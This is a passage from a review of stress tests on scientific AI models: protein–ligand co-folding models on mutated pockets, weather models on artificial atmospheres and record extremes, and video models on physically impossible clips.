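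Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first methyl group was added. Masters and colleagues call this the expected response, but in their own simulation the sugar was still bound 81% of the time at that stage. The other three models barely moved it, which agrees better with the simulation. From the second methyl group on, Chai-1 agrees better. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved the sugar out only gradually, and Boltz-1 kept even the fully methylated version close to the original site. A single drastic change shows only whether a model responds, but a series of small changes can also show whether it responds too early or too late.

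The other ligand test replaced ATP's negative phosphate tail with one, two or three positively charged groups, which the positively charged part of the CDK2 pocket should repel. Using one group had little effect on any model's prediction. With three groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule partly out of the pocket but left its ring system in place, while RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 hardly moved it.

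In the simulations, none of the three charged molecules took up the original position. The partial moves may still be right, because the researchers included the tail when they calculated the RMSD, so a molecule with its rings in the pocket and its tail swung away could have counted as unbound. The predictions that left the tail in place clearly conflict with the simulations.

### Objections from the referees

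In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature Communications* published with the study, one referee argued that the failures were perhaps unsurprising, because developers designed these models for proteins and ligands that are known to bind. The archive contains practically no examples of a ligand that fails to bind, which may well explain the behaviour. The models must place the ligand somewhere, but they can place it anywhere on the protein, so the objection does not explain why the predicted position stays the same when the pocket no longer has room for the ligand.

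Another referee pointed out that AlphaFold 3's confidence in the ligand was above 90 for the original complexes and fell below 90 after the changes. The referee argued that the authors should discuss only structures that score above 90, because unreliable structures shouldn't be expected to obey physics. The authors replied that fewer than 5% of the unmutated CASF complexes score that high, although about 80% of the unmutated complexes are predicted correctly, so this filter would discard nearly all the useful predictions.

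The drop in AlphaFold 3's confidence after mutation is partly reassuring, but the result for scores above 80 shows that the drop is often too small to serve as a warning. To judge how well the score works as a filter, a user would also need to know how many complexes stay above 80 after mutation, and the percentages alone do not give that number.

The first manuscript covered so few proteins that the referee Carlos Outeiral called it "at best a compilation of two case studies". In response, the authors added the CASF complexes and MEK1. They also repeated some AlphaFold 3 predictions with other random seeds and saw the same behaviour. They ran the detailed comparison of the four models with default settings. Under these settings, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 generate five structures and keep the one with the highest confidence score, while the other two models generate only one. Small differences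 between the models on a single protein may therefore be due to chance.

A referee also asked whether the mutated proteins would still fold, since a pocket in an unfolded protein is meaningless. The authors used AlphaFold 3 to predict the structures of the mutated CASF proteins without their ligands, and 95% of the predicted structures were within 1.5 Å of the original. This check is circular because, if the model tends to ignore mutations, it will predict the original fold whether or not the real protein would keep it.

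The same referee asked for experimental evidence that the changes weaken binding, but the study had none for its mutants. Such evidence exists for other proteins. *CONFIDE* (2025) describes a single mutation that abolishes binding of the drug fenebrutinib, although Boltz-1's predicted structure shows no significant clash. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) finds that AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 have limited accuracy in predicting how point mutations deform proteins.

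Funnel metadynamics is too slow for hundreds of complexes, which is a problem for anyone planning a similar test. Two faster methods were therefore tried on the cases already simulated. MM/GBSA relaxes the predicted complex, computes its energy, and subtracts the energies of the protein and the ligand on their own. A more negative result means stronger binding. For redocking, the ligand was removed from the predicted structure, and the docking program Smina placed it again.

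| Complex | Bound probability, metadynamics | MM/GBSA energy (kJ/mol) | RMSD after redocking (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDK2 with ATP, unmutated | 0.61 | −193.5 | 2.7 |
| Removal | 0.42 | −198.1 | 2.6 |
| Packing | 0.00 | −236.2 | 2.3 |
| Inversion | 0.00 | −34.4 | 9.4 |
| Glucose, unmodified | 0.91 | −158.5 | 13.8 |
| Glucose, one methyl group | 0.81 | −166.3 | 4.5 |
| Glucose, two methyl groups | 0.06 | −170.3 | 4.3 |
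| Glucose, three methyl groups | 0.00 | 156.3 | 1.1 |

MM/GBSA gives ATP a better score in the packed pocket than in the natural one. Smina misplaces ordinary glucose by 13.8 Å but places the triply methylated version, which should not bind, almost exactly at the original site. This may partly be because both methods started from the co-folding model's own structure, in which the pocket had already formed around the ligand. Neither score can serve as the reference answer here. The table also shows that a formula with explicit physical terms can fail the test, so failure alone does not indicate a flaw specific to neural networks.

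### How the alignment can hide a mutation

Most co-folding models use more information than the user enters. A program first searches databases for natural proteins with similar sequences and aligns the sequences so that corresponding residues share a column. This multiple sequence alignment contains information about the structure, because residues that tend to change together across species are often in contact. The program may also retrieve templates, which are known structures of related proteins.

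CDK2 has 298 residues. Mutating 11 of them leaves 96% of the sequence intact, so the search will very likely find the same relatives and templates as before. The model then receives almost the same input as for the natural protein. The mutations appear in only one row of the alignment. The other rows, perhaps thousands of them, come from proteins with a working pocket and still contain the cue the tester meant to remove. Masters and colleagues give this as the reason the failures are unsurprising.

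One of their referees made the same point to argue that the study was not new. In the *Peer Review File*, the authors answered that alignments contain no record of how proteins and small molecules evolved together, and that Chai-1 fails in a similar way without using an alignment. The Chai-1 result is suggestive but not conclusive, because Chai-1 can also use features from a protein language model, a network trained on huge numbers of natural sequences. These features may supply much of the same evolutionary information.

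Korbeld, Viliuga and Fürst (2026), in *Limitations of the refolding pipeline for de novo protein design*, directly tested how the alignment affects predictions of protein shape, though not of ligand position. They took 50 small natural proteins and changed 10% to 60% of the residues at random, making 64 variants at each level. They used AlphaFold 2, the predecessor of AlphaFold 3, to predict the structure of every variant with the alignment, without it, and with the alignment masked at the mutated positions. They counted how often the prediction stayed within 2 Å of the natural structure with a confidence of at least 70.

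When AlphaFold 2 had the full alignment, over 60% of the variants still met this standard with 30% of their residues mutated. Masking the mutated columns made almost no difference, so the untouched columns were enough to reproduce the natural shape. Without an alignment, almost no variant met the standard once 20% of the residues had changed. The sequences and the network were the same in all three conditions, so the alignment must cause most of the insensitivity.

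Removing the alignment, however, does not make AlphaFold 2 reliable at assessing mutations, because some of its apparent sensitivity to them comes from low starting confidence. Without the alignment, the network rarely reached a confidence of 80 even on the natural sequences, so a small disturbance could push a prediction below the cut-off of 70. When Korbeld and colleagues repeated the experiment with artificial sequences that start from higher confidence, the share of variants that met the standard at 20% mutation rose from almost none to about 20%.

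### Two hundred mutated proteins

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, mutated whole proteins instead of pockets. They chose 200 proteins whose structures became public after AlphaFold 3's training data ended. Of these, 100 have a single chain and 100 have several, and only 50 in each group have a relative in the older archive. The researchers replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% of the residues with the most disruptive substitutes they could choose, such as a large polar residue for a small oily one. They favoured positions near the middle of the sequence, which are more likely to lie in the protein's core. Targeting buried residues directly gave nearly the same results.

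Each comparison used AlphaFold 3's own prediction for the unmutated protein as the reference. This suits a test of whether the output changes, because errors in the original prediction do not affect the comparison. The TM-score measured similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, where a score above 0.5 usually indicates the same overall fold.

Single-chain proteins kept the same predicted fold on average when 40% of their residues were mutated. At that level, more than 40% of multi-chain proteins kept their predicted folds too, but the interfaces between chains changed much sooner. About half of the interfaces no longer matched the original prediction at 20% mutation. Deleting up to 10% of the residues left most single-chain folds intact. The predicted folds generally collapsed only at 70% mutation.

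AlphaFold 3's average overall ranking score fell from 0.73 when 5% of a protein's residues had deliberately disruptive mutations to 0.62 when 20% did. Both scores are above 0.6, a common threshold for high confidence.

These results narrow down the possible explanations. Feldman and colleagues ran AlphaFold 3 without templates, so it does not need them to reproduce the original fold. Results were similar for proteins with and without relatives in the older archive, so a similar sequence there is not necessary either. The researchers also repeated the database search for every mutated sequence, in case reusing the original alignment had caused the effect. The new alignments made the predictions slightly less sensitive to mutation.

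ESMFold, a structure predictor that uses a protein language model instead of an alignment, responded much earlier, with its predictions for single-chain proteins diverging sharply between 20% and 40% mutation. For one protein with 40% of its residues mutated, the TM-score was 0.75 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.29 for ESMFold. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI, 2026) reports a similar contrast from separate work by its researcher Makhatadze, who found that AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold2 produced more implausible structures for variant sequences than ESMFold and OmegaFold, which also uses a language model.

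ESMFold's larger changes are not necessarily more accurate. ESMFold is less accurate than AlphaFold 3 on natural proteins, and nobody has determined the real structures of these mutants. Many would probably have no stable structure, which a model that must output one set of coordinates can indicate only through low confidence or a disordered shape. The study therefore gives strong evidence that AlphaFold 3's predictions change too little, but it does not show that ESMFold's predictions change correctly.

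Alignments may not influence all co-folding models equally. *bish-bash-fold* examines the internal features of two such models and finds that AlphaFold 3 is less sensitive than Boltz-2 to degraded alignments and sequences, so a test result for one may not carry over to the other.

### Whether the network can represent physical forces

Even with better inputs and examples of failed binding, a network might lack a practical way to compute the forces between atoms. *Boltz-1 as a force field* investigates this possibility by giving Boltz-1's architecture a different task. Instead of predicting a structure, it has to learn the energy E of an arrangement of atoms. Physics derives the forces from the energy:

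Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ

The force Fᵢ on atom i points in the direction in which moving the atom lowers the energy fastest. Two atoms that nearly touch have a high energy that falls steeply as they separate, so they repel each other. A network that learns the energy accurately can therefore detect that an overcrowded pocket is physically unfavourable.

Boltz-1 performed worse at this than networks designed for the purpose, and the study traces the problem to the attention mechanism. Attention updates the numbers that describe one atom by combining information from the others. In its general form, the weight that atom j receives in the update of atom i is proportional to

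exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d + bᵢⱼ)

The vectors qᵢ and kⱼ, each of length d, come from atoms i and j separately. The pair bias bᵢⱼ depends on both atoms, so it is a natural place to encode the distance between them. The study finds that learning energies accurately requires a suitable encoding of distance in this term, and that Boltz-1's version of the term does not support the task. Revising the encoding, along with other simple changes, significantly improved how well the model learned energies.

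This identifies a plausible obstacle, but the improvement is in energies, not ligand placement. A developer would still have to train a co-folding model with the new encoding and test it on the altered pockets. Even then, the model might leave the ligand in place if its alignment still described the natural pocket.

The newer Boltz-2 has also learned at least some patterns that agree with physics. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, developed a way to sample even very rare outputs and estimate their probabilities. For the MEK1 complex that Masters and colleagues used, which is now in the training data, Boltz-2 assigns 92% probability to a position within about 0.5 Å of the experimental one and 7.9% to a position in which one ring of the inhibitor is turned. No experiment supports the second position, and force-field calculations show no stable state there. Hasyim suggests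 that it comes from training structures of MEK1 with ATP-like molecules, most of which have a similar chemical group at the same spot.

Hasyim's experiment on another enzyme, p38α, resembles the packing test, except that a second ligand fills the pocket. When a compound called 4-FPP is the only ligand, Boltz-2 places it in the ATP pocket in 99.97% of predictions. When Hasyim added a drug that binds in that pocket, Boltz-2 placed 4-FPP in a different pocket 99.99% of the time, and force-field calculations broadly agreed with the energy barrier for leaving that second pocket. A co-folding model can therefore relocate a ligand when another ligand occupies its usual pocket. But the training data contain structures with ligands in each of these positions, including a closely related pair bound at the same time, so Boltz-2 could have produced the right answer either by memorization or by modeling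 the physics.

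## Testing weather models with unnatural and unprecedented states

A learned weather model could forecast ordinary weather well by memorizing past weather, since a few decades of records include something similar to most days. Researchers have therefore tested these models on artificial states that never occur and on real or withheld extremes beyond anything in the training data. One model's responses to artificial states suggested that it had learned real physics, but the tests on extremes suggested that such models cannot extrapolate far beyond their training examples.

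### How a learned model steps the atmosphere forward

A weather model describes the atmosphere as numbers on a global grid. Pangu-Weather, for example, uses points 0.25° apart. At each point it takes four surface variables, plus the temperature, humidity, wind and height of the air at 13 pressure levels. Its network N turns the state x at one time into the state a step later:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

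Pangu-Weather makes longer forecasts by feeding its output back in as input. It has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so a 32-hour forecast uses the 24-hour network once, the 6-hour network once and the 1-hour network twice. The networks are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Physics-based forecasts also advance in steps, but they compute each step from equations for moving air, whereas Pangu-Weather is trained only to minimize error in the next state. It may therefore have learned a shortcut, matching the current weather map to similar past maps and outputting what usually followed.

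### Four artificial atmospheres

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, started from a seasonal average of ERA5, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. Left alone, the model would drift away from this average, so they subtracted the drift at every step:

x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + h

Here x̄ is the average state and h is an optional change to each output. If x starts at x̄ and h is zero, the state never changes, so any later weather must come from a disturbance the testers add. They confined each disturbance to one region because physics limits how fast its effects can spread. They expected Pangu-Weather to fail by responding across the whole globe at once, since nothing in its training prevents that.

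The heating experiment warmed part of the tropics around 120°E by 0.1 °C a day. According to theory, low-level winds should converge along the equator, a swirl should form on each side of it, and waves should spread to higher latitudes. Pangu-Weather produced all of these. The waves grew gradually, changing the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface (about halfway up the atmosphere by mass) by more than 100 m after 20 days. They were larger in the winter hemisphere, as expected.

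Hakim and Masanam next gave the model a dip in the 500 hPa surface over the western North Pacific, a pattern that usually precedes a winter storm. A surface low should form east of such a dip, and a train of waves should spread downstream. The model produced the low within two days, and the waves reached western North America by day four. When they repeated the run with the summer average, the storm was much weaker, as it should be.

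They also built an unbalanced state by lowering the 500 hPa surface by up to 100 m without adding the winds that normally circle such a low or changing the temperature. The air should first accelerate inward, and then, over several hours, the Earth's rotation should turn it until it flows around the low. In the model, the wind blew inward at about 5 m/s after one hour. After three hours it had turned clockwise and reached about 10 m/s, and after six it nearly followed the contours. At the equator, where the Earth's rotation has little turning effect, the wind turned more slowly.

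For the hurricane experiment, Hakim and Masanam placed an area of low pressure in the tropical Atlantic. Hurricanes probably need a starting disturbance of a certain strength, and they draw energy from condensing water vapour. In the model, lows shallower than about 5 hPa did not intensify, while deeper ones grew rapidly. When they set the humidity to zero, a low that had previously become a hurricane quickly decayed.

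Simple matching to past maps does not easily explain these results. ERA5 contains no completely dry tropical atmosphere and no deep isolated dip without wind around it. The responses also changed with latitude, season and moisture as theory had predicted in each case.

However, Hakim and Masanam mainly compared the patterns of the responses with theory and earlier studies. They did not run a physics-based model on the same inputs, so they could have missed a response of the wrong strength. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) scores responses against observations or physics-based models. It tests NeuralGCM, which combines a solver for the equations of air motion with neural networks, by applying an artificial cyclone and changes in ocean temperature.

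The zero-humidity run also lacks a control, and setting some other variable to an absurd value might have stopped the storm too. A series of gradually drier runs would show whether the storm's growth decreases by the right amount as moisture falls. Ideally, a tester would switch off condensation itself, but Pangu-Weather has no separate component for it. *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models* (2024) suggests that disabling a process might require retraining the network on simulations without it, in which case the results might not apply to the original network.

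Finally, none of the four experiments required Pangu-Weather to predict an unprecedented outcome. Its training data cover 39 years of hurricanes, so even a seed that grew into a strong storm became a kind of weather the model had been trained on.

### Removing the strongest storms from training

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, controlled the training data so that the outcome would be unprecedented for the network. They used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and FourCastNet, a learned model that takes relatively little compute to train. Air pressure at sea level is normally about 1,013 hPa, and a lower value at a cyclone's centre means a stronger storm.

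| Version of FourCastNet | Global snapshots removed from training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Shows what the network can do with all the data |
| No strong cyclones | All with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics (25% of the data) | Makes the strongest cyclones unprecedented |
| Random removal | The same number, chosen at random from those without strong cyclones | Controls for the smaller amount of data |
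| No strong cyclones in one basin | Those below 988 hPa in the western Pacific or, in another version, the North Atlantic | Tests whether storms from other oceans can fill the gap |

They trained each version from five random starts, for 25 networks in total. The test set was the 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, a threshold roughly equivalent to Category 5, the highest hurricane class.

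The full and random-removal versions forecast the storms' growth fairly well, though both made the storms somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones had some skill on the first day, but its storms' growth slowed sharply as the pressure approached 988 hPa, and the forecast pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When Sun and colleagues started this version from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it forecast a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and nothing in the output indicated a problem.

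Ordinary scores did not reveal this failure. The version trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the full version on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of the strongest cyclones.

This version's training data included no tropical pressures below 988 hPa, although winter storms at higher latitudes often had pressures that low. Those storms did not help, because they get their energy from temperature contrasts and have a different relationship between wind and pressure. Strong cyclones in other oceans did help, since the versions that lacked strong cyclones in only one basin did much better there than the version that lacked them everywhere, and many of their forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. In the western Pacific, the version trained without strong local cyclones matched the full one on three of 13 storms.

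Controlling the training data gives stronger evidence than collecting unusual storms from the archive. A model may fail on a collected storm because the storm is hard to forecast, or succeed because the training data contains a close match from somewhere else. This experiment kept the test storms and the architecture the same. FourCastNet could forecast these storms when trained on the full data, and randomly removing a quarter of the data did little harm. The absence of strong cyclones from the training data is therefore the best explanation for the failure.

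The design requires a lot of computing, as each of the 25 networks took about a week to train on four graphics processors. It also tests how FourCastNet learns, not how well the version in use forecasts storms, since that version was trained on data that included strong cyclones. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same limitation because those models learn in a similar way, but they tested only FourCastNet.

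### Heat, cold and wind beyond the record

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing models on real records from 2018 and 2020. For every land grid cell s outside Antarctica and every calendar month m, they found the highest temperature in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017:

r(s, m) = max x(s, t), over all times t in month m

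A later temperature x(s, t) was a heat record if it exceeded r(s, m). Wind records were defined in the same way, and cold records were temperatures below the corresponding minimum. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These are far from independent, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

They compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They needed this baseline because record-breaking weather might be hard for any method to predict. Across all weather, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking weather, HRES did better at almost every lead time, which is the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it predicts. Its advantage was greatest in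 the first few days.

The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, as if each location's forecasts had a soft limit. HRES also underestimated large heat and wind records, but by much less. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

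Two studies from October 2026 dispute this interpretation. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out that a network trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the average of possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's possible temperatures follow a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The ideal forecast of the average is 38 °C. On average, this forecast is about 3 °C too low for days that turn out hotter than 40 °C and about 4.7 °C too low for days hotter than 42 °C. Selecting days by how hot they turned out can therefore be enough to produce errors that grow with the margin above the record.

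This does not explain why HRES did better. If HRES were one random draw from the same distribution, it would also average 38 °C on the selected days and be too low by the same amount.

The choice of reference data explains part of HRES's advantage. Following common practice, Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5 but scored HRES against its own analyses, the estimates of the current atmosphere from which its forecasts start. They had used ERA5 to select the records, and HRES's analyses were slightly milder on those occasions, so HRES had an easier target. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison for two-day forecasts, scoring all the models against the same reference. On heat and cold records, all three learned models beat HRES when the reference was ERA5, but HRES beat them when the reference was its own analyses. On wind records, HRES had the smaller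 error with either reference.

Zhang and colleagues had also used HRES's analyses as a common reference, both to select records and to score every model. HRES still beat the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, even though GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned theirs on those analyses for 2016–2021, a period that includes both test years. But this check used only the reference that favours HRES. The evidence of a deficit is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

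### Models that forecast probabilities

Newer learned models produce an ensemble of possible forecasts instead of one average. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's 50-member physics-based ensemble. It evaluates the probability forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if the record occurs and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results for heat records in 2022, with HRES's analyses as the reference.

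| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, 12 hours to five days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | Baseline | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

After a simple statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble missed about as few records as the learned ones, so its original high miss rate was partly due to forecasts that were too similar to each other. The learned models still had better Brier scores. Most of their advantage disappeared with ERA5 as the reference, but it returned when Wessel and colleagues used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Against those measurements, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% to 19% and WeatherGen by 7% to 16%, depending on the time of day.

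Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, on increasingly extreme thresholds:

u = r + k·s

Here r is the old record, s is the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's maximum, and k sets how far beyond the record the threshold lies. The score covers both the probability and the size of an exceedance. For heat two days ahead, the learned ensembles beat the physics-based one by 18% to 34% at the record itself and by 55% to 62% at k = 2.

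The larger figure does not mean that the learned models forecast the most extreme heat well, because much of their advantage came from fewer false alarms. The physics-based ensemble predicted heat above the k = 2 threshold about eight times as often as it occurred. Only 28 combinations of grid cell and time actually passed that threshold, and on those WeatherNext 2 had an 18% larger error than the physics-based ensemble. A fair score must penalize false alarms, or a model that always predicts extreme heat would score best, but a tester should also report the errors on the events that happened. The results for wind were mixed, and one small model, GenCast-mini, did worse than the physics-based ensemble at every threshold.

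These studies narrow the gap for heat but do not overturn the cyclone result. A global model may have trained on conditions similar to a local record, since a record-breaking day in London can resemble an ordinary summer day farther south. FourCastNet's success across ocean basins suggests that similar examples from other regions help. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether learned models can forecast cyclones beyond the historical record.

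Models that forecast probabilities can also perform poorly in a different climate. In *Architectural Sensitivity of AI Weather Prediction Models to 3D Structural and Seasonal*, Amiramjadi, Roth and Nowack (2026) started four models from real states in 1955 and 2023 and from a simulated 2049 climate. From the 2049 start, GraphCast drifted toward the cooler climate of its training data. GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, became too warm over the southern oceans and lost nearly all its skill by day ten. NeuralGCM and AIFS, another learned model, were more stable.

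### Checking whether a forecast is physically consistent

Some benchmarks test whether a forecast's winds, temperatures and pressures are consistent with one another. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) checked ten-day forecasts throughout 2020. Relative to ERA5, Pangu-Weather's atmosphere lost about 0.27% of its water per day and GraphCast's gained about 0.18%. GraphCast's forecasts also became blurred, as the smallest wind patterns it represented with realistic energy grew from about 320 km to 1,127 km across. NeuralGCM's water content and fine detail stayed much steadier.

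A forecast can follow a physical balance too closely. Real air departs slightly from the ideal balance between temperature and the thickness of an air layer, and ERA5 adds further small departures. The learned models' forecasts were closer to this balance than ERA5 was, and Kasteleyn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of blurring.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremePhysBench*, therefore use ERA5 as the target instead of a perfect balance. Their benchmark, from November 2026, covers 820 episodes of heat, cold, heavy rain and tropical cyclones from 2022 to 2025. It computes 25 physical quantities, such as the flow of moisture into a rainy area, from both the forecast and ERA5. It then converts each difference E into a score:

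score = 100 · exp[−(E/S)²]

S is a fixed scale for each quantity. The learned model FengWu had the highest overall score, 46.0, while Aurora scored highest on cyclones. GFS, the American model, came last with 26.8 even though it forecasts from physical equations, so the score measures agreement with ERA5 rather than consistency with physical law. The learned models also started from ERA5, whereas GFS started from its own analyses. Using those analyses as the reference raised its score only to 30.3.

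The physical scores capture differences that standard error measures can miss. For tropical cyclone Meari, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast differed by no more than 10% on each of 15 standard error measures, but their physical scores were 9.5 points apart.

Physical consistency is still a poor guide to whether a model can forecast an unprecedented storm. Sun and colleagues checked the balance between pressure and wind around each cyclone:

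g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Z is the height of a pressure surface, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed around it, g is gravity, and f is a factor for the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 satisfied this equation. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from the full version of FourCastNet and from the version trained without strong cyclones violated it to a similar degree. Only the full version could forecast the strongest storms.

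None of these checks gives a forecaster advance warning. Engelke, Gnecco and colleagues (2026), in *A Turing test for physicality in AI weather models*, propose giving a suspicious state to several learned models and treating unusually strong disagreement among them as a sign that the state is unphysical. This worked on a simple chaotic system but may work less well for real extremes, because Zhang and colleagues found that learned models tend to make errors on the same records.

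### Why a correct response and a missed extreme can go together

Pangu-Weather passed all four artificial tests, yet it was among the models that underpredicted records. The mathematics of the artificial tests helps explain this. For a small disturbance x′ around the average state, Hakim and Masanam's procedure is approximately

x′(t + 1) ≈ N′(x̄) x′(t) + h

The term N′(x̄) describes how the output changes when the input moves slightly away from the average. Decades of ordinary weather contain disturbances in many directions around the average, so a network can learn the right responses even if the average itself is not in the training data. The forecast of an extreme, however, depends on how the network behaves far from the average, where it has few or no training examples.

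The zero-humidity state was also far from any training example, but the expected response was a return to calm, familiar weather. FourCastNet wrongly weakened storms that were stronger than its training examples. If Pangu-Weather also tends to weaken unfamiliar extremes, that could partly explain why it passed the humidity test. Training on squared error can also shrink a peak even when the network has learned what causes it, and a test that compares only patterns would not detect this.

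The version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones showed both behaviours in a single forecast. It began to intensify young storms with some skill, then nearly stopped intensifying them as they approached the lowest tropical pressure in its training data.

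## Showing impossible events to video models

The correct outcome is easier to state for everyday objects than for hurricanes. A rolling ball does not pass through a brick, and almost anyone would notice if it seemed to. Testers can therefore give a video model two clips, one showing a possible event and one an impossible event, and check whether the model tells them apart.

This design, known as violation of expectation, comes from research on infants, who cannot say what they expect. Experimenters show infants two similar scenes, one of which contains an impossible event, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, it presumably violated an expectation. They might also look longer because that scene is more eye-catching, so experimenters usually let them get used to similar scenes first.

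Tests of video models need a similar safeguard, because the two clips in a pair necessarily show different motion. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, describe a benchmark that shows every scene in four versions. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path that may have a brick in the way:

| | Ball rolls straight on | Ball changes course |
|---|---|---|
| No brick | Possible | Impossible |
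| Brick in the way | Impossible | Possible |

Each motion is possible in one row and impossible in the other. A model that merely predicts changes of course less accurately gets the top pair right and the bottom pair wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

### Turning prediction error into a surprise score

Much of this work tests V-JEPA, a family of joint-embedding predictors from Meta. These models predict an internal description of the missing parts of a video instead of their pixels. An encoder network turns frames into lists of numbers, and a predictor network estimates the numbers for parts of the video hidden during training. The models train on ordinary videos, with no labels for what is physically possible.

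To test the model, a program cuts each clip into short overlapping windows. The model receives the first frames of a window and predicts the description of the rest:

surprise(w) = d( p(f(C)), g(T) )

C is the opening frames of window w and T is the frames that follow. The encoder f describes C, the predictor p uses that description to estimate the next one, and a second encoder g describes what T really contains. The distance d is usually the average absolute difference between the two lists of numbers. "Surprise" is only a name for this error. The score for a pair is

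S = average surprise(impossible clip) − average surprise(possible clip)

and the model is right if S is positive. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and then either reappears or does not:

| Window | Ball reappears | Ball has vanished |
|---|---|---|
| Ball approaches the screen | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Ball goes behind it | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Ball is due to reappear | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Rest of the clip | 0.55 | 0.56 |
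| Average | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Here S = 0.57 − 0.56 = 0.01, so the model gets the pair right. The numbers are invented but realistic. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) reports averages for vanishing objects of about 0.57 for impossible clips and 0.56 for possible ones.

Possible clips differed from one another by more than that gap, with a standard deviation of about 0.016. This makes judging a single clip much harder than comparing a pair, because a possible clip with a lot of movement can have higher average surprise than an impossible clip with little movement. For single clips, the highest surprise in any window worked better than the average.

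Video-language models answer questions about clips in text, so they need another method. The tester either shows the model a single clip and asks whether the event could happen, or shows it both clips and asks which is impossible.

### V-JEPA on simpler scenes

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on pairs of clips from three older benchmarks. It picked out the impossible clip 98% of the time on IntPhys, which uses simple computer-generated scenes. Its accuracy was 66% on GRASP, which covers more kinds of violation, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses filmed objects. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two video-language models did little better than chance.

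As a control, they ran the same tests on networks with random weights. An untrained network cannot have learned any physics, so if it beats 50%, it must be responding to some low-level difference between the clips. On GRASP's tests of whether unsupported objects fall, 20 untrained networks averaged 58.4%, while five trained copies of a smaller V-JEPA averaged 98.1%. The trained copies also did significantly better on objects that vanish, jump from place to place or change shape, but not on objects that change colour, pass through each other or fail to move when hit.

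These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the number of opening frames that gave each model its best result on each kind of violation. V-JEPA still scored above chance with one fixed setting. Progress on GRASP has been modest since then. *Time-JEPA* (2026) adds training on physical time series and reaches 57.8% on GRASP pairs, 2.2 points more than a matched model without that training.

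### IntPhys 2

The near-perfect score on IntPhys prompted the harder benchmark. Bordes and colleagues built its 1,416 clips in Unreal Engine, a program for making video games, with realistic lighting and often a moving camera. There are four kinds of violation: objects vanish or appear, change their form or surface, jump from place to place, or pass through solid things. In every scene, something temporarily hides part of the action.

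Three people rated each clip after watching ten clips of possible events to get used to the simulator. The table shows the accuracy of their majority verdict and of the models on the main set of 1,012 clips and on 344 held-out clips whose answers are not public.

| | Main set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 56.1% |
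| V-JEPA | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The V-JEPA models had an easier task than the people, since they compared the two clips in a pair while people judged one clip at a time. Each model's main-set score is also the best from several settings. V-JEPA 2's held-out score comes from a single run on 172 pairs, and guessing would score at least that high about 5% of the time.

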